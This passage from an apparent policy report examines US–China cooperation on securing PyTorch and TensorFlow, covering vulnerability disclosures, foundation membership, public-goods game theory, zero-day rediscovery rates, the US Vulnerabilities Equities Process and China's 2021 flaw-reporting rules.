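PyTorch's record cannot be counted in the same way. When *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries* (2023) compared the two frameworks, TensorFlow had 407 published advisories and PyTorch had only four reported vulnerabilities. The paper studies fuzzing, which tests a program by automatically feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones break it. To learn what such inputs should look like, the researchers searched the ordinary problem reports on PyTorch's GitHub page and found 98 that they judged to describe security flaws.

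So PyTorch had far more than four flaws. Its users had reported most of them as ordinary bugs, with no CVE number or advisory to credit whoever found them. Counting PyTorch's advisories from that time would therefore mainly show which problems the project chose to announce, and would miss anyone in either country who reported a flaw as a bug or submitted a fix.

The evidence for recent years consists mainly of individual cases. The best documented is the flaw in `torch.load`, CVE-2025-32434, which Ji'an Zhou and Li'shuo Song of Alibaba Cloud reported to PyTorch. According to their biographies for the DEF CON talk, Zhou had previously helped Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle with the security of their products, and Song had found several flaws in Google's Chrome browser.

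Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), a machine-written summary of the researchers' talk at another conference, Black Hat, adds that their attack worked against vLLM and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for using models. It also reports that both projects have since made repairs. The summary may contain mistakes, but its claim about vLLM fits that project's own advisory, which acknowledged that vLLM's earlier protection had failed.

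The repair took a long time to reach some users. The advisory in OSV dates from April 2025, but OSV's separate entry under the flaw's CVE number links to a December 2025 notice from Debian's long-term support team, which maintains older releases of a popular version of Linux. Anyone relying on that team for PyTorch apparently waited more than seven months after the flaw became public. According to Conference Intel's summary, some projects' code also required one specific PyTorch version, which left their users exposed long after a repair was available. It is unclear how long PyTorch took to repair the flaw after Zhou and Song reported it, because neither their talk summary nor the advisory gives the date of the report.

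Alibaba Cloud had reasons to want the flaw fixed for all PyTorch users. It runs PyTorch for its own business and for its cloud customers, and uses it with vLLM and SGLang. Fixing only its own copy would have left customers who installed PyTorch themselves at risk.

Peng Zhou, an associate professor at Shanghai University, looked for software that opens pickle files from model hubs unsafely. In *How to Make Hugging Face to Hug Worms*, a 2024 presentation at the Black Hat Asia conference, he showed how to get past the scanners for dangerous files and how a malicious model could carry a program that spreads by itself. In his biography, Zhou claims more than 30 CVE numbers for flaws in open-source web and AI software, without a breakdown by project. Talks like this help defenders test their scanners, but they also give attackers ideas.

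Chinese organisations also report flaws in NVIDIA's closed software, and the company publicly credits them. These credits cannot be used to calculate a share like the one for TensorFlow, because they do not show how much of the work each person did or how serious the flaw was.

Help has also gone the other way. ReversingLabs, which exposed the false Alibaba packages on PyPI, has its headquarters in the United States.

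### Chinese companies in the PyTorch Foundation

Chinese companies also have a formal role in running PyTorch. Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation in October 2023 at its highest level of membership, which gave it a seat on the governing board. According to the PyTorch Foundation (2023), Huawei's representative, Fred Li, would help set the foundation's policies, bylaws and general direction.

Three more Chinese companies joined the PyTorch Foundation in September 2026. The Stack's *PyTorch Foundation adds Chinese tech trio as members* reports that Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon joined Huawei at the top membership level, now called Platinum, while Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, joined at the lower Gold level. Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon each received one seat on the governing board and one on the Technical Advisory Council. Alibaba Cloud is represented on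 the board by Junhua Wang, a vice president, and on the council by Tao Ma, whose team works on operating systems and compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a chip.

Chinese participation extends beyond these four companies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence develops FlagGems, a library of basic operations for AI chips. At an earlier event, the PyTorch Foundation announced that FlagGems had joined the PyTorch Ecosystem, a group of related projects.

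Companies did not have to join the PyTorch Foundation to report flaws. Zhou and Song reported the `torch.load` flaw to PyTorch more than a year before their employer joined, and Tencent was reporting flaws in TensorFlow in 2018, before the foundation existed. To report a flaw, a company needs only a way to contact the maintainers and some confidence that they will act on the report.

### Most of the contributions are for hardware

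The companies joined mainly to make PyTorch work well on their own chips. Huawei said in 2023 that it wanted to get the most out of its Ascend processors. Cambricon, another AI chipmaker, promised in its conference talk to "harden" the parts of PyTorch that do not depend on any one maker's chip. It meant making these parts work reliably with more kinds of hardware, not protecting them from attackers.

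Alibaba Cloud's announcement, published by the PyTorch Foundation, lists support for many chips, better compilers and experience of keeping very large systems stable. Neither its announcement nor Huawei's includes security among its aims. The closest thing to security work in September's announcements came from Ant Group, whose speakers were to explain how to use existing open-source tools to build a secure environment for running AI agents. These tools include Kata Containers, which isolates programs from each other. Such an environment protects the company running the agents but does not repair PyTorch itself.

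Supporting more chips can add to the security work, because each new chip needs its own code, which somebody has to check for flaws. But the companies that write this code also come to know the framework well, which makes their engineers better at finding flaws in it.

Some stability bugs are also security flaws. If a function crashes when it receives an empty table, an engineer may have to restart a training job, but an attacker who can choose the input can use the same crash to shut down a service. Many of the flaws in TensorFlow's advisory table are of this kind. If Alibaba Cloud's engineers contribute the stability work they have promised, some of it will probably fix security flaws without anyone labeling it as security work, as happened with the 98 PyTorch bugs that had no advisories.

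The Linux Foundation's figure of more than 250 contributing organisations in China also does not measure security work specifically. It covers contributions of every kind to six projects, from support for a new chip to a corrected spelling mistake in the documentation. The foundation does not publish how many of these organisations have ever reported or fixed a security flaw.

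## Does fixing the same code count as cooperation?

Ji'an Zhou reported the `torch.load` flaw and PyTorch's maintainers fixed it, which made users in both countries safer without any agreement between their governments. Whether this counts as cooperation depends on how the word is defined and on what each party would have done out of self-interest alone.

### Definitions of cooperation

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use "cooperation" broadly and note that scholars disagree on its meaning. They divide it into *coordination*, in which parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals separately, and *collaboration*, in which they pursue shared goals together. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU declared a shared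 intent about AI but planned no joint work. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes collaborated when they ran a joint testing exercise.

By this definition, the repair of `torch.load` was probably collaboration. Zhou and Song reported the vulnerability, the maintainers fixed it, and all of them wanted it fixed. Two companies that each patch their own copy of PyTorch without telling anyone are not cooperating, even if their patches are identical.

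In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane uses a stricter definition of cooperation, which separates it from *harmony*. In harmony, each party does what suits it, without regard for the others, and this happens to help the others too. In cooperation, parties adjust their behaviour to what others want or are likely to want. If their policies clash and nobody adjusts, the result is *discord*.

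When a company repairs PyTorch because its own servers keep crashing and a rival benefits, the result is harmony. The company cooperates if it also adjusts its behaviour, for example by delaying its blog post about the flaw so that the rival has time to update.

Keohane describes the adjustment as a process of negotiation but adds that it need not involve bargaining, since one party can change course to spare another harm. He also allows for nongovernmental actors, so companies and volunteers can cooperate in his sense. He judges cooperation between governments, however, by the policies those governments follow.

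Graefrath and Jahn, in *Conceptualizing Interstate Cooperation*, sort cooperation between states into three types. It is "minimal" when states coordinate their policies tacitly, "thin" when they do so explicitly, and "thick" when they act jointly. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated minimally on anti-satellite weapons. Both experimented with them in the 1960s and 1970s, but even without a treaty, neither made a sustained effort to deploy them, because each expected the other to follow if it did. Accidental coordination doesn't count as cooperation in their account, because each state must at least intend not to obstruct the other's goals.

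Tacit cooperation is easier when each side can respond to what the other does. Keohane cites work by the political scientist Robert Axelrod and others, which found that combining threats and punishments with promises and rewards works better than relying on persuasion and good example. Upstream fixes work badly as rewards or punishments because a company that puts a fix into PyTorch gives it to everybody, including rivals who have never contributed, and cannot take it back. The company could stop contributing in protest, but then its own systems would suffer too. It has more control over early warnings about flaws and its engineers' time.

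### When one company will pay for everybody

To work out what self-interest alone would produce, economists distinguish public goods from club goods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a *public good* as something that everyone can have and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A repair to PyTorch fits this definition well, but a repair to NVIDIA's closed nvJPEG library is a *club good*, which many people can use at once but whose owner can keep others out. NVIDIA's licence allows it to withdraw the CUDA Toolkit from a whole country.

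*Free-riding* means benefiting from a public good without contributing to it. How much free-riding to expect depends on how people's efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) adds two cases to the usual one, where contributions add up. With a *best-shot* good only the largest contribution counts, and with a *weakest-link* good only the smallest does.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applied these ideas to computer systems. In his model, each party gains a value *v* if the system works, and each unit of its effort *x* costs *c*. A party's expected gain is *P(F) × v − c × x*, where *F* is the sum of everyone's efforts, the largest of them or the smallest, and *P(F)* is the probability that the system works.

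Finding and fixing a single flaw is a best-shot problem, because one correct patch is enough. Suppose a flaw in PyTorch threatens two cloud companies, one in Hangzhou and one in Seattle, and finding and fixing it costs 4 in money and engineers' time. The table shows each company's net gain if the repair is worth 6 to each of them and if it is worth 3.

| What the companies do | Repair worth 6 to each | Repair worth 3 to each |
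|---|---|---|
| Neither fixes the flaw | 0 each | 0 each |
| One pays for everything | 2 for the payer, 6 for the other | −1 for the payer, 3 for the other |
| They split the cost | 4 each | 1 each |

If the repair is worth 6 to a company, that company comes out ahead even if it pays for everything. One self-interested company is enough, so the repair is not evidence that anyone cooperated. Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, classifies goods like this as "single best efforts", which one state or a few can supply without the rest. Blomquist and colleagues similarly suggest that great powers might provide some AI safety for their own benefit and help everyone else as a result.

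If the repair costs 4 and is worth only 3 to each company, a company that pays alone loses 1. Neither will do it, although the repair would bring them 6 in total. If somebody repairs the flaw anyway, the companies have probably made an arrangement, or one of them has taken the other's interests into account.

Even when the repair is worth 6 to each company, their interests do not fully match, because each would rather let the other pay. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, and Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, find it in some public goods that cross borders. If the two companies choose at the same moment without talking, then in the symmetric equilibrium each makes the repair with a probability of one in three. Leaving the work to the other company then brings an average of 6 × 1/3 = 2, the same as a company gains by doing it. The flaw stays open four times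 in nine, and both companies pay for the same work one time in nine.

A report to the maintainers prevents much of this waste, because they can tell the second finder that a repair is already under way. So coordination can help even if one company would eventually have paid for the whole repair.

The test is hard to apply because outsiders usually cannot see what a repair is worth to a company. Finders may also get private rewards, such as publicity. If a repair is worth 3 to a company's own systems and the publicity is worth another 2, the company will pay 4 for the repair without any help. Zhou and Song's report brought them publicity and protected their employer's business, so it may well have been worth more to Alibaba Cloud than it cost, which makes it weak evidence of cooperation.

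Self-interest can also explain why a company repairs the shared code and not just its own copy. Suppose a private patch costs 3, plus 1 to reapply it to each new version of PyTorch, while an upstream repair costs 5 once. The costs are equal after two new versions, and the upstream repair is cheaper from the third.

More users do not necessarily solve the problem. In Varian's model, when the parties are identical and their efforts add up, their total effort stays the same as more of them join, while the amount that would be best for the group keeps rising. PyTorch's huge number of users makes each repair more valuable overall, but does not give any one user more reason to contribute.

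Varian also finds that the work falls to whoever has the most to gain relative to their costs, even if another party could do it at lower cost. The work on TensorFlow was divided better than this, with Chinese companies doing much of the searching for flaws and TensorFlow's own team, who knew the code, writing the repairs. But some of this division was unavoidable, because outsiders could not add repairs to the official version themselves.

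### Guarding the right to publish

Securing a project's releases is a weakest-link problem because they are only as safe as the least careful person who can publish them. An attacker needed just one stolen PyPI token to publish malicious versions of Microsoft's durabletask, however well everyone else guarded theirs.

Suppose a project has two maintainers, one in Hangzhou who protects her account at level 5 and one in Seattle who protects his at level 2. The project is protected only at level 2, so her extra effort adds nothing and she might as well drop to 2. But if he moves up to 5, she has a good reason to stay at 5.

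Varian finds many stable outcomes of this kind. In each, the parties make equal efforts, up to the most that the less motivated one would choose. If the parties have the same costs and benefits, the best of these outcomes is also the best for the whole group. The two maintainers can reach it without paying each other, as long as each has a reason to believe that the other is being careful.

According to Hirshleifer, people who choose freely how much to contribute come closer to providing enough of a weakest-link good than of an ordinary public good, and fall furthest short with best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, with participants who contributed in turn. As the theory predicts, free-riding was lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods. Unlike participants in an experiment,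 though, companies deciding how much to spend on security usually do not know what they stand to gain.

A common rule can give maintainers the assurance they need. Varian suggests a legal rule under which a court sets a level of due care, and anyone who falls short of it pays for the other party's losses. Open source leaves little room for this because licences such as MIT and BSD disclaim liability. But SLSA's published requirements could serve as the due level, and a registry could enforce them by refusing uploads that fall short. Maintainers who follow such a rule adjust to what others need. This is closer to Keohane's idea of cooperation than a lone repair is, even though the rule would apply to everyone, not specifically to American and Chinese developers.

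PyPI's quarantine and the security companies that scan new packages can keep one careless maintainer from causing a disaster. Arce and Sandler use the term *weaker-link* for goods where the smallest contribution matters most but more effort by others still helps, and they count protection against computer viruses on a network among them.

In one of their examples, each of two countries can contribute zero, one or two units, at a cost of 2 per unit. If both contribute two, each gains 4 after costs, but either could gain 4.5 by cutting its contribution to one, so this arrangement does not last. In the stable outcomes, one country contributes one unit and gains 1, while the other contributes nothing and gains 3. Free-riding returns because each country is partly protected by the other's contribution. Similarly, a maintainer who expects a scanner to catch any bad release within the hour has less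 reason to protect her token.

Varian finds that when parties have different costs, adding more of them makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on their combined effort, and less reliable if it depends on the weakest link. A new contributor to PyTorch, Chinese or American, may spot a flaw that others have missed, but each new person with publishing rights adds an account that an attacker could steal.

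### Embargoes, paid maintenance, audits and board seats

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a vulnerability waits for a fix before publishing, and this embargo can leave the finder worse off. Suppose a finder gains 5 by publishing immediately but only 4 by waiting, because someone else may publish first. Publishing immediately harms other users by 6. A finder who ignored that harm would publish immediately, so one who waits is giving up 1 to spare other users a loss of 6, which is the kind of adjustment Keohane has in mind.

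Zhou and Song presented their attack at conferences after the repaired version was out. They may also have had selfish reasons for this, but Keohane does not require unselfish motives. In his account, governments pursue what they see as their own interests even while they cooperate. It is enough that Zhou and Song acted differently because of what other people needed.

An embargo also works only if everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret. One leak in either country can end it for all of them.

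Under this test, paid maintenance may or may not count as cooperation. If a chipmaker pays engineers to maintain the part of PyTorch that supports its own chips, as Huawei does for Ascend, the work is probably worth more to it than it costs, so it probably isn't cooperating. Every company relies on the system that builds and publishes PyTorch's releases, but none of them sells it. If several companies pay for its upkeep through a foundation because none would pay alone, they are cooperating. Membership fees could work like this, but they also buy publicity and sometimes a board seat, so paying them is weak evidence of cooperation.

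An audit, in which specialists search a whole project for flaws, is harder for one company to justify than the repair of a known flaw. The company pays before knowing whether the audit will find anything, and its competitors get the repairs for free. An audit of PyTorch that American and Chinese companies commissioned together would therefore be strong evidence of cooperation. A company that orders an audit of a library on its own before building it into a product may only want the product to be safe.

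Holding a board seat doesn't involve repairing code, so the example with the two cloud companies is little help in judging it. Board members have to make decisions together, which is explicit cooperation between their companies. It becomes security cooperation when they vote on something like a budget for audits. Chinese companies' stated reasons for joining the PyTorch Foundation mostly concerned chips and performance, and a board can spend years on those topics alone.

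### The argument that this is cooperation

Disclosure is the strongest argument for calling this work cooperation. Many researchers in China have privately reported flaws to American-hosted projects when they could have published them, sold them or kept them secret. Researchers at Chinese companies continued to do so after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

Fixing the same code could count as cooperation even without a treaty, since treaties often require little beyond what countries would have done anyway. Arce and Sandler give the example of the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions. When it was adopted in 1985, most of the countries that signed it had already made the required 30% cut or were well on the way. Coordinated disclosure has no signatories, but it does change what people do when they find a vulnerability.

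Bucknall and colleagues count some one-sided acts as cooperation too. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union because safer Soviet weapons were in its own interest. An American-hosted project that publishes a fix also makes a rival country safer, and loses little by doing so.

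Joint defence may deter attackers whom separate efforts would not. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. Suppose defence costs 4 per unit of effort, working software is worth 3 to each of two companies, and the attacker's ratio is 1. The attacker keeps going against either company alone, whose ratio is 4/3, but gives up against both together, whose ratio is 4/6. Real attackers do not all calculate this way, but thieves such as TeamPCP do have costs, and they rob people in many countries.

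### The argument that everyone is serving themselves

A sceptic can accept all these facts and still object to calling this cooperation. The Permissive Action Links are a poor comparison, because the United States chose the Soviet Union as the recipient and wanted Soviet weapons to be safer. PyTorch, by contrast, publishes its repairs to the whole world. Developers in Shenzhen benefit in the same way as developers in São Paulo, and there is no sign that the maintainers had either city in mind.

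The people involved also had ordinary reasons for what they did, such as protecting customers and building reputations. They would probably all have done the same if the United States and China had been close allies. Bucknall and colleagues make the related point that companies and academics may work with people in a rival country for reasons unrelated to the rivalry, as when companies need their products to work together. They reported in 2025 that researchers in the two countries still worked together extensively, while the governments cooperated much less on AI.

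Those who call this cooperation can reply that, for Keohane, people's reasons for adjusting to one another don't matter as long as they adjust. That argument is strong for coordinated disclosure but weak for a repair that a company would have made anyway. Even for disclosure, it establishes cooperation only between Alibaba Cloud's researchers and PyTorch's maintainers, not between the United States and China.

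The US government's vulnerability database has an entry on the `torch.load` flaw that developers in China can read, but this is weak evidence of cooperation because the database covers publicly known flaws in general, whoever finds them. A better argument is that both governments let their engineers fix the shared code, which might be tacit restraint of the kind that limited anti-satellite weapons. That would require each government to leave the engineers alone partly because it expected the other to do the same. If a government had never thought about PyTorch, its inaction would not be restraint. The TensorFlow and PyTorch advisories contain no evidence of such a bargain.

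*De facto cooperation* is a fair name for conduct that makes both rivals safer without any agreement between their governments. The term is loose, because it covers both harmony, where each side's own work happens to help the other, and cases where engineers adjust their work to each other's. Judging by the disclosures, the engineers have cooperated but their governments have not.

The difference matters most if relations between the two countries get worse. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett points out that no world government can force countries to supply a public good, so their arrangements must be self-enforcing. A repair that is worth more to one company than it costs meets this condition, because the company will make it whatever the two governments think of each other. Embargoes and shared budgets are more fragile because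 each party has to believe that the others will do their part.

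## Why would a government repair a flaw it could exploit?

A company that repairs PyTorch loses little when the repair also protects its rival, but a government can be worse off when its rival is safer. Intelligence agencies break into foreign computers through flaws in software. An agency that learns of a flaw in shared code can either tell the developers, who will fix it for users everywhere, or keep it secret and use it for spying or attack. If the agency keeps it secret, engineers in Hangzhou and Seattle cannot repair it. Specialists call a flaw with no public fix a *zero-day*, and code that takes advantage of a flaw an *exploit*.

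### When keeping a flaw pays

Suppose an American agency finds a flaw in PyTorch, and an exploit for it would bring in intelligence worth 10. If China finds the same flaw and uses it against American systems, the United States loses 40. If the chance of that is *p*, keeping the flaw secret is worth 10 − 40*p* on average. Having it fixed brings neither the gain nor the risk, so it is worth zero. Keeping it secret is therefore the better choice only if *p* is below 10/40, or 25%. A Chinese agency can do the same calculation with the countries reversed.

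These numbers are invented, and the threshold depends on how much the agency's own country uses the software. If a framework runs almost entirely in the rival country, the loss at home might be only 5, and the agency gains by keeping the flaw even if the rival is certain to find it. Most American AI developers use PyTorch, so the loss might be closer to 100, which lowers the threshold to 10%. Sharing software therefore gives a government a selfish reason to have it repaired, even though the repair also protects the rival.

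The rival may find the flaw through its own research, work it out from an attack it notices, or steal the exploit. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. The WannaCry worm, which spread using one of these tools, locked computers in about 150 countries, including hospital systems in Britain and payment systems at petrol stations in China.

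The longer a flaw goes unrepaired, the more likely the rival is to find it. If the rival has a 6% chance of finding it each year, the total chance passes 25% in the fifth year. At 22% a year, it passes 25% in the second. If an exploit yields a gain of 10 every year, the agency can instead compare each year's gain with that year's risk and reconsider annually.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

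The *rediscovery rate*, the share of flaws that someone else finds independently, is the closest thing to a measurement of *p*. Two 2017 studies estimated it from very different data.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits from a private research group, dating from 2002 to 2016. They checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public, then imagined an organisation that regularly reviews its stock and discards the flaws that others have disclosed. With a review every year, a median of 5.76% of the stock became public between reviews. With a review every 90 days the median was 0.87%, and over the whole 14 years it was about 40%. The yearly figure varied widely from year to year, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

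The same report contains evidence for a higher rate. For the 127 exploits with usable dates, Ablon and Bogart estimated an average life of 6.9 years before the flaw became public. Their model assumes the same risk every year, which means that about 13.5% of secret flaws become public in a year, more than twice the headline rate. The difference probably comes from the samples, because the 127 exploits were all either still secret or publicly known, while the larger stock also contained flaws of uncertain status and flaws that developers had accidentally removed while rewriting code. The headline rate is also a median, which gives little weight to the worst years.

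Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software developers' records instead of a private stockpile. They collected 2,679 flaws in Google's Chrome browser and Android operating system, Mozilla's Firefox browser, and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They kept only flaws rated high or critical, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium-severity ones. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties had reported it.

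In total, 340 flaws, or 12.7%, were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only 3.5% for OpenSSL. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries within a year came in the first month after the original report.

The first version of the paper, from July 2017, had higher figures. Schneier announced in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* that 15% to 20% of flaws were found at least twice within a year. He also suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the NSA had kept secret and others had then found. Some of Chrome's apparent rediscoveries later turned out to be automatic reports from Google's own testing system or repeated reports by the same person. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) acknowledged two mistakes, and the October revision lowered the rates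 and dropped the calculation about the NSA.

The corrected figures could be too low or too high. People rarely report a flaw again once a fix is public, so the records miss anyone who would have found it later. An OpenSSL contact told Herr and colleagues that an open-source project might fix a flaw in as little as seven days, which leaves little time for a second report. Two groups found Heartbleed, a famous flaw in the OpenSSL library, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. But people also sometimes submit one flaw under several names to collect more reward money, which inflates the rate.

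Neither study measured the chance that a rival secretly finds the same flaw, which is what matters to an agency. hboeck, a security blogger, objected that without access to everyone else's secret finds, RAND could not know how many of the flaws other people had discovered. Counting those secret finds would make the rate higher than 5.76%. But some of the people who make a flaw public are defenders who report it to the developer, which ends the exploit's usefulness without causing the loss of 40.

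The table applies the published rates to an exploit worth 10, assuming that if anyone rediscovers the flaw, it is the rival, who then uses it. A positive number means that the government benefits from keeping the flaw.

| Loss if the rival uses the flaw | 5.76%, Ablon and Bogart | 12.7%, all software in Herr and colleagues | 21.9%, Android in Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
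| 100 | 4.2 | −2.7 | −11.9 |
| 200 | −1.5 | −15.4 | −33.8 |

With a loss of 40, keeping the flaw secret is the better choice at every published rediscovery rate. With a loss of 100, the decision depends on which study's rate is used. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article on the American review process, concluded that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose. Herr told CyberScoop, a security news site, that a high rediscovery rate should mean either fewer secret flaws or closer scrutiny of them, though he was referring to the uncorrected figures.

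Neither study covers machine-learning software. Two TensorFlow advisories from 2021 credit both Qihoo 360 and Baidu, which hints that rediscovery happens in such software, but the two companies may have worked together.

Economists and security specialists also disagree about how many flaws there are. If software contains very many, fixing one protects users very little, because an attacker can find another. Ablon and Bogart point out that this could justify keeping flaws, but so could the opposite case, where flaws are so hard to find that nobody else is likely to discover them. They cite Bruce Schneier, who believes flaws are plentiful, and the security specialist Dan Geer, who believes they are scarce enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them.

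### What AI systems do to the odds

AI systems can now search code for flaws at scale. Anthropic judged one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, so capable that it restricted access to selected defenders. Such a tool changes the value of the exploit, the loss and *p* at the same time.

Suppose PyTorch contains 100 undiscovered flaws that are equally difficult to find, and an American agency holds one of them. If Chinese researchers find 10 of the 100, there is a 10% chance that the agency's flaw is among them. If an AI system helps them find 40, the chance is 40%, well above the 25% threshold. The chance would be higher still if both countries' systems tended to find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues made a similar observation about older tools, noting that attackers are more likely to be using a testing program if it is widely available. The group RAND studied may have had so few collisions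 partly because its methods differed from those of people who report flaws publicly.

AI also helps the software's maintainers find flaws. If they find this one within a few months, the exploit might be worth only 4 instead of 10, and the threshold falls to 10%. AI could also let a leaked flaw do harm sooner. Ablon and Bogart found that BUSBY needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and a system that shortened this would leave defenders less time.

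AI could favour secrecy in two ways. First, a country with a much better system than its rival may believe that only it can find certain flaws, and may be right for a while. Second, if AI uncovers many flaws, repairing any one of them could seem pointless. If a rival already knows of five other flaws that are just as useful, closing a sixth prevents almost no harm. But the agency presumably has substitutes too, so it gives up almost nothing by reporting the sixth.

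Repairing flaws one at a time then matters little to either side, but repairing most of them at once could matter a great deal. AI makes it possible to find that many, though people still have to check the reports and publish the fixes. AI probably strengthens the case for repair when both countries have similar tools. The case is weakest in the months when one country is clearly ahead.

### How the United States decides

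The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP. "Equities" here means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The White House published the current form of the process in a charter in November 2017. It works in these steps:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The agency describes the flaw and the products affected and recommends either disclosure or secrecy.
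2. The secretariat tells the other participating agencies, normally within one business day, and asks whether they have an interest in the flaw.
3. Interested agencies have about five business days to agree or object. If they object, they discuss the matter with the agency that submitted it.
4. An Equities Review Board decides, by consensus if it can and otherwise by a vote. Its members include intelligence and defence agencies as well as the departments of Commerce, Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security.
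5. An agency that disagrees with the decision can take it to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.
6. If the board chooses disclosure, an agency tells the software's developer, within seven business days where possible. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the flaw every year until someone discloses it or it becomes public.

The charter lists questions that resemble the model above, such as how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely it is that somebody else will find the flaw. Herr and colleagues argue that rediscovery matters most for widely used open-source projects and encryption libraries, because a secret flaw in them exposes far more people. That argument applies to PyTorch, which is a widely used open-source project.

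The process sometimes leads to repairs. In January 2020 Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates and publicly credited the NSA with reporting it. Windows users in China got the same fix as users in America.

The review process has considerable gaps. It rests on presidential policy, which a president can change, though Congress has required some reporting on it. Agencies may also have signed agreements with a contractor or foreign partner that forbid disclosure. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. Ablon and Bogart cite a reported price of about $1 million. The FBI said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

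The public also cannot see how often the board chooses secrecy. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it had reviewed internally in products made or used in the United States. A government report for 2023, released by Senator Ron Wyden, put the number of disclosed flaws at 39. The board had reviewed ten of these in earlier years and had evidently decided then to keep them secret. The report did not say how many flaws were still secret, so nobody outside the government can calculate a disclosure rate.

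No one on the board represents open-source maintainers or foreign users. The board can consider the safety of developers in Shenzhen only indirectly, for example if keeping a flaw secret would harm relations with another country or American companies' sales there.

The process covers flaws the government learns about. American law has no general rule requiring a company to report a new flaw in its software to an intelligence agency or a ministry before fixing it, but China has adopted one.

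### China's two-day rule

Three Chinese government bodies jointly issued rules on software flaws on 12 July 2021, which took effect on 1 September. Duan and Xie, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explain that the Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates supervision and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology carries out most of it. The third body is the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

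The main duties fall on companies that provide "network products", a term broad enough to include most software. According to *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021), a provider must ensure that flaws in its own products are patched promptly and help users take precautions. The Record, a security news site, adds that Article 7 requires the provider to report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days, including the product's name and version, the technical nature of the flaw and the harm it could do. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, still lists the two-day deadline but applies it to "network operators", which would cover more companies than Mok's summary does.

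Other articles limit what researchers may do with a flaw. Article 4 forbids "illegally" collecting, selling or publishing information about flaws, according to the text quoted in The Hacker News' *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government*, so ordinary research remains possible. The Record described the article simply as a ban on these activities. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, reports that platforms generally may not publish a flaw before a fix exists. They also need government approval to publish during major events. A supplier that fails to fix or report a flaw can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000.

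Article 9 also forbids giving unpublished information about a flaw to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's own provider. This exception keeps coordinated disclosure legal, so a researcher in Hangzhou who finds a flaw in PyTorch may privately tell its maintainers, wherever they live. Article 6, which HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* reproduces in part, encourages people to report flaws to the provider. Under Article 7, a company that finds a flaw in an upstream component of its own product must notify that component's provider immediately.

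The exception fits a company like NVIDIA, which is plainly the provider of nvJPEG, better than an open-source project. PyTorch has maintainers at many companies, and other projects, such as vLLM, depend on it. Someone who finds a flaw in PyTorch might want to warn vLLM's developers too, but they are not PyTorch's providers. A cautious researcher in China would probably tell only PyTorch's maintainers and leave them to warn everybody else, which takes time.

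The two-day rule also complicates upstream embargoes. Suppose a Chinese cloud company finds a flaw in PyTorch, which is part of a service it sells. It tells the maintainers, and because its own product is affected, it must also tell the ministry within two days. The maintainers may need several weeks to prepare a fix. During those weeks, the ministry holds a technical description of an unpatched flaw that almost every American AI developer is exposed to.

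In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso investigated where these reports go. They traced the ministry's database to other government systems, one of which shares information with technical partners. The partners included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a company that had done work for the Chinese military. According to B2B Cyber Security, a German trade site, Cary and Del Rosso suspected that the database was steadily supplying zero-days to Chinese hacking groups.

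They showed that intelligence officers could see the reports, but their evidence that the officers used them is much weaker, and no one has publicly traced a particular attack to one. Microsoft said in 2022 that a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese groups probably reflected the rules' first full year. Microsoft can see many attacks on its own products, but a rise in one year could have other causes.

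The rule makes it easier for Beijing to find flaws, because companies do the work. It should also make Washington more willing to repair them. Chinese organisations found many of TensorFlow's flaws, and if they now have to tell the ministry what they find, an American agency keeping a flaw in shared code secret should assume a greater chance that China knows about it too.

### Alibaba Cloud and Log4Shell

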